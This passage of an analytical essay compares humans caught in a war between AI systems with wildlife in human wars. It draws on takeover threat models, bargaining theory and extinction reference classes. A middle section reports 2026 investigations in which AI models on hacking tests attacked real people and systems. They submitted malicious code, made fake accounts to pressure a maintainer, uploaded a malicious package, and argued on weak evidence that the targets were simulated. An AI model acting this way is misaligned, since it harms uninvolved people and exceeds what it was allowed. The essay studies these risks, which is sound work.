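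Agreements become harder with more parties. If nine of ten equal systems pause for 30 days and the tenth keeps growing, its share rises from 10% to 18%. Each system has to worry that any of the other nine could cheat in this way. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the related point that even if some systems see no reason to expand quickly, the expansion will happen anyway if others want it, unless the systems coordinate or fight to stop it.

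An enforceable agreement also protects humans only if it includes terms that protect them. Two systems that each care slightly about people could include a pause while giving up almost nothing. If only one cares, it might have to offer the other something in return, though this could still be a small concession once neither is afraid of falling behind. If neither cares, they could just as easily agree to divide up Earth and use it.

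## How well the comparison holds

Two AI systems that cared nothing for humans would protect them in a peace agreement only if humans had something to offer or could do damage. Wildlife can't bargain with an army, so people might fare better than animals in this respect, but other differences would leave them worse off.

### What humans would be worth to AI systems

AI systems have no use for meat or ivory, so they would lack one of the main reasons fighters kill wildlife. But if they had no use for people at all, they would also have less reason to keep people alive.

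The comparison depends partly on whether bystanders are worth more to the warring sides dead or alive. Ivory traders want dead elephants, but AI systems that still needed people to run power stations, mines and chip factories would have a selfish reason to protect them. Armies once needed horses, and so fed and sheltered them. The horses still died in enormous numbers in the First World War, partly because an enemy gains by killing whatever the other side depends on.

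This kind of protection might cover few people. Suppose an AI system needs 10 million workers, and each of them needs nine other people to provide food, medicine and housing. That makes 100 million people, or a little over 1% of the 8 billion alive today. The number would presumably shrink as the system built more robots.

People who hope that advanced AI would trade with humans often hear the reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who writes for AI Impacts, thinks this reply is mistaken about ants. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops and carry glue into cracks, and nobody can force them to do this work. She guesses that a colony of a million ants would work for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. In a day, the colony could carry off about 70 grams of crumbs, more than she expects to find on the floor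 of a small cafeteria.

In her view, this trade doesn't happen because humans can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems can already talk to people, so neither obstacle would stop them from trading with humans.

Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people can eventually. Humans would then have less to offer AI than ants have to offer humans. But this could happen well after AI becomes powerful, and people might have a range of niche uses in the meantime.

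Animals that understand people complicate the comparison, because good communication makes a weaker party easier to command as well as easier to reward. Dogs and horses follow instructions and work for food, but their owners set the terms and breed them to suit human needs.

In the simplest trade in Grace's essay, the ants leave the house and the owner doesn't kill them. This trade would matter most in a war. An army can warn villagers to leave before it shells them, but it can't warn a herd of buffalo. Sending a warning would take an AI system almost no time, unlike pausing its growth, so even very slight concern for people might be enough to make it send one. The main drawback for the system is that a warning could reveal its plans to its rival. People would also need somewhere safe to go.

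### Bargaining, alliances and resistance

Humans who still controlled weapons, factories or power stations could offer to help one side as well as to stay out of the way. Suppose two AI systems each control 49% of the world's military capacity, humans control the other 2%, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the capacity in the war. Each system then has a 50% chance if humans stay out, and a 51% chance if humans join it. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources out of concern for people would give up 1%, ten million times as much, to have them as allies.

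If an alliance with humans raised one AI system's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, its rival would have an equally strong reason to destroy the human forces, since that would raise its own chance from 49% back to 50%. Staying neutral might be safer for humans, but either system could still attack to stop them from joining the other. Eight billion people would also struggle to make and keep a promise of neutrality, and a few saboteurs could make everyone else's promise hard to believe.

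The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines why bargains between humans and AI systems might fail. He writes about wars between the two, not wars among AI systems, and assumes that the AI is roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks a far stronger AI would have no more reason to bargain than a person has when stepping on an ant-hill, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap grows. The 2% in the example above is therefore crucial. If humans controlled only a millionth of the world's military capacity, they would matter almost as little to the outcome as buffalo.

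Even when both sides have something to offer, a bargain can fail because it weakens a side that has to enforce it. In Goldstein's example, an AI that agrees to have an off switch becomes less able to hold humans to their side of the deal. An alliance could fail in the same way, since humans who handed their power stations to one system would have little power left to enforce its promises. Goldstein also suspects that many people would refuse to negotiate with AI at all, because they would see it as a docile servant and feel certain of winning.

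Goldstein's most useful idea for bystanders concerns the limits that enemies observe while they fight. He draws on Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can keep a war limited without negotiating if both recognise an obvious place to stop, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Schelling called these stopping places focal points.

Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which two sides choose between total and limited war. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

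| | Rival fights a total war | Rival fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoffs are:

limited war = 0.4p

total war = 0.1(1 − p) + 0.3p

Limited war is better when p is above one half. In the race to expand described earlier, a system gained by cheating even if its rival kept to the agreement. Here, a side that cheats on a restrained rival gets 0.3 instead of 0.4, so each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, and a focal point can provide that confidence.

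Goldstein worries that a war between humans and AI systems would lack focal points, because the systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. A state that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI without cities gets nothing from such an exchange.

Two AI systems would resemble each other more than either resembles humanity, so they might find it easier to agree on limits. They could both refrain from destroying stored copies of each other, for example, but that would not protect people. A rule against killing humans would benefit the systems only if each had people it wanted to keep alive. That could be true if the war grew out of a rivalry between two countries and each system still relied on its own country's workers. Otherwise the rule would restrict each system without benefiting it, and each would be tempted to break it.

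Goldstein proposes, among other things, giving AI systems physical territory so that both sides have borders to respect. Borders might also help human bystanders in a war between AI systems, since people would know which land to avoid. But borders would also give each system a secure base from which to fight.

Levin's forecast of either few deaths or near-extinction depends on people fighting back. Wildlife offers some support for the idea that resistance can backfire. Herders in Balochistan, for example, wiped out the local snow leopards for killing livestock. Unlike leopards, humans can threaten to resist and then call it off in return for safety. Success depends on humans having enough power for the threat to matter, and on few enough of them continuing to fight after a truce.

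### Concern for people in current AI systems

Many of today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about why killing people is wrong, whereas soldiers don't learn their values from wild animals. These systems can also describe what people need far better than a soldier can describe what a wild animal needs. Developers can train them further to avoid causing harm, while wild animals have no say in soldiers' upbringing. As a result, even a misaligned system might end up with some concern for people.

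However, humans know better than anyone what harms people and still kill each other in wars, so knowledge alone does not prevent harm. Two investigations published in autumn 2026 looked at what AI models do when avoiding harm gets in the way of a task. Neither involved a war or AI systems fighting each other.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts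 to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation. A model on a long task can't keep everything it has done in view, so it works from a written summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to the summary from just before the attack, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

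After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than information about who would suffer. That is worrying for humans in a war between misaligned AI systems, because the systems might not obey anyone's prohibitions.

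The model often justified the attack by concluding, on poor evidence, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI must be running the software project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. If they are right, the attack is close to indifferent harm, since it did not come from hostility toward the maintainer.

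Of the seven models in the replay, only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
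| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their output also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5's did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have a stronger tendency to avoid harming people, or they may just be better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated.

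A low attack rate can also reflect a lack of ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was some practical obstacle, not the harm an attack would do. A more capable model with the same attitude would presumably attack more often.

In September 2026, Anthropic had published an assessment of four earlier incidents that also happened during hacking tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

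The models in these incidents responded to different evidence. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most replays.

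Anthropic's own simulation is less reassuring about the newer models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in at most 1% of runs. The two tests used different scenarios and measured different actions, so we can't use either rate to predict how the models would behave in a new situation, let alone a war.

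There are also reasons not to make too much of the incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In all four incidents, one copy of a model was working alone on a task people had given it, and it did not try to hide what it was doing. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts.

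The incidents undermine the argument that AI systems will spare people because they have learned what people value. Mythos 5 could identify the harm when asked, but it attacked anyway, even though only a hacking exercise was at stake. A system fighting for its survival would have a much stronger reason to explain the harm away.

### Refuges and recovery on one planet

Even large human wars don't reach everywhere. Nearly 30% of Africa's larger protected areas had no war between 1946 and 2010. Donors in peaceful countries paid Garamba's guards, and Kenya took in northern white rhinos. A global war between AI systems might leave no peaceful country to help the others, especially if it disrupted the cables, satellites and supply chains that nearly all countries share.

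A war between AI systems could also be narrower than a human war. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may fight mainly over information and control of the internet rather than territory. If so, the fighting itself might kill few people. But hospitals, water companies and food distributors depend on the same networks, so people in many countries could lose the protection of these services at once.

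A refuge like the DMZ would be harder for people to find. The danger there protects wildlife by deterring farmers, hunters and builders who have no part in the conflict, but in a war between AI systems the main threat to people would come from the systems fighting it. A minefield would not deter a system that could replace its machines. Land between two AI systems would shelter people only if building there was too risky for both systems, or if neither had a use for the land.

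People would also have to feed themselves. The world uses roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. The DMZ covers about 1,000 square kilometres, so a refuge of that size would support only half a million people even if all of it were good farmland. A refuge for 100 million people would need about 200,000 square kilometres of cropland, and considerably more without fertiliser or fuel. Flat, sunny farmland is also a good place for solar panels, so expanding machines would be unlikely to overlook it.

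Humans might not be strong enough to defend a refuge themselves. The closest equivalent to Garamba's rangers would be an AI system whose goals included human survival and that could hold some territory. It would not have to win the war to protect some people. The rangers at Epulu never controlled most of the Okapi Reserve, but many of the reserve's remaining elephants lived near them. But the system's rivals could threaten the people to extract concessions from it, as rebels did with Virunga's gorillas.

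Recovery would be slower for humans than it was for Gorongosa's antelopes. If a share s of a population survives and the population then grows at a yearly rate g, the number of years it needs to return to its old size is:

t = ln(1/s) / ln(1 + g)

The human population has never grown by much more than 2% a year. At that rate, recovering from a 90% loss would take about 116 years, and recovering from a 99% loss about 233. Gorongosa's buffalo, growing by about 10% a year, need around a fifth of that time. Unlike the animals, human survivors would have written knowledge, which could help them rebuild lost industries. But the park was able to bring in buffalo and wild dogs from elsewhere, and there is no outside human population to draw on.

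The antelopes also recovered because most of the people hunting them eventually stopped. After a war between AI systems, the winner would still be there and could still want the land. To recover, people would need the winner to leave them enough farmland, water and clean air for several generations. If the winner had no concern for humans, they would be no safer after the war than during it.

### Losses from living beside a stronger species

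Humans also destroy wildlife in peacetime, so the loss we attribute to a war depends on what we think would have happened without it. Gorongosa lost about 90% of its large animals over 15 years of war. If their numbers would otherwise have held steady, as they did on average in peaceful African parks, the war accounts for the whole loss. If their numbers would have declined by 3% a year, like those of Africa's monitored wildlife as a whole, about 37% of the animals would have been lost without the war, and the war accounts for the other 53 percentage points.

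The peaceful parks are the better comparison for Gorongosa because it was also a protected park. The right baseline for humans living beside powerful AI systems is less clear. Humans would resemble animals in a well-run park if the systems set land aside for people and respected it, but would be more like wildlife outside a park if the systems expanded without doing so.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to quantify this record of living beside humans. He used reference classes, which are sets of past cases that forecasters use to estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case. One of his classes is the arrival of a newly capable species. He uses the share of other species it drives to extinction as a rough starting estimate of the chance that superhuman AI would drive humans to extinction.

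He began with the loss of about half of the world's megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) after humans arrived. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and he knew of no extinctions that they had caused. He therefore added versions of each estimate that spread the human toll across all eight species of great ape, or all 450 or so species of primate.

| Human toll | Humans alone | Average per great ape species | Average per primate species |
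|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species lost after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| Mammal species projected to disappear within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff also included mammals that people had introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters had no effect.

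He then considered two ways to allow for speed, since most of these extinctions took thousands of years. If AI acts no faster than a biological species, the human-based estimates for its first 50 years fall to about zero. If the losses depend on the amount of thinking done, AI could do as much thinking in 50 years as humanity did over the whole period, and cause the full loss.

The resulting estimates for 50 years range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69%. The highest figure is the share of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) that disappeared, not of all species. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and a later part of the document gives the average as 8.24%. The method of averaging makes a much bigger difference, since a weighted geometric mean, which gives less influence to a few high numbers, is 0.52%.

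Dividing by the number of apes or primates is the most questionable step, because it treats the appearance of gorillas as the same kind of event as the appearance of humans. If superhuman AI would stand to people roughly as people stand to other animals, the undivided figures of 16% to 67% are the better guide. However, humans would be an unusual species for AI to drive extinct. They are large and breed slowly, like many of the lost megafauna, but they number in the billions and live on every continent except Antarctica.

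Critics often object that this approach turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the set of past cases that suits its argument. Freitas-Groff's own estimates vary widely with the set used. When he instead used known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks, the average chance over 50 years was 0.0054%, about 1,200 times lower. A class based on past inventions gave 3.94%, and one based on serious defects in consumer products gave 2.29%.

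Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. This is a fair defence of making the list, but it doesn't settle how much weight each class deserves. He gives the most weight to newly capable species. His average estimates across all the classes of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how he combines them. He finds it much more likely that AI would take control of a large share of humanity's resources.

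None of the species estimates depends on war. People did not have to fight each other for mammoths to disappear, although changes in climate may also have contributed. In African parks, even frequent war seldom wiped out a population. The two records can't be compared directly, because the ancient extinctions took place over tens of thousands of years and the park records cover a few decades. Still, the wildlife record suggests that war reduces a population quickly, while sharing land with a stronger species for a long time is more likely to wipe it out.

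War can even hold back the peacetime threat, as it did when guerrillas kept ranchers out of parts of Colombia's forest. A war that destroyed AI systems' factories might give people more time, but only if it was very destructive. If the systems doubled their capacity every 30 days, as in the earlier example, the war would need to destroy half of it every 30 days just to stop it from growing.
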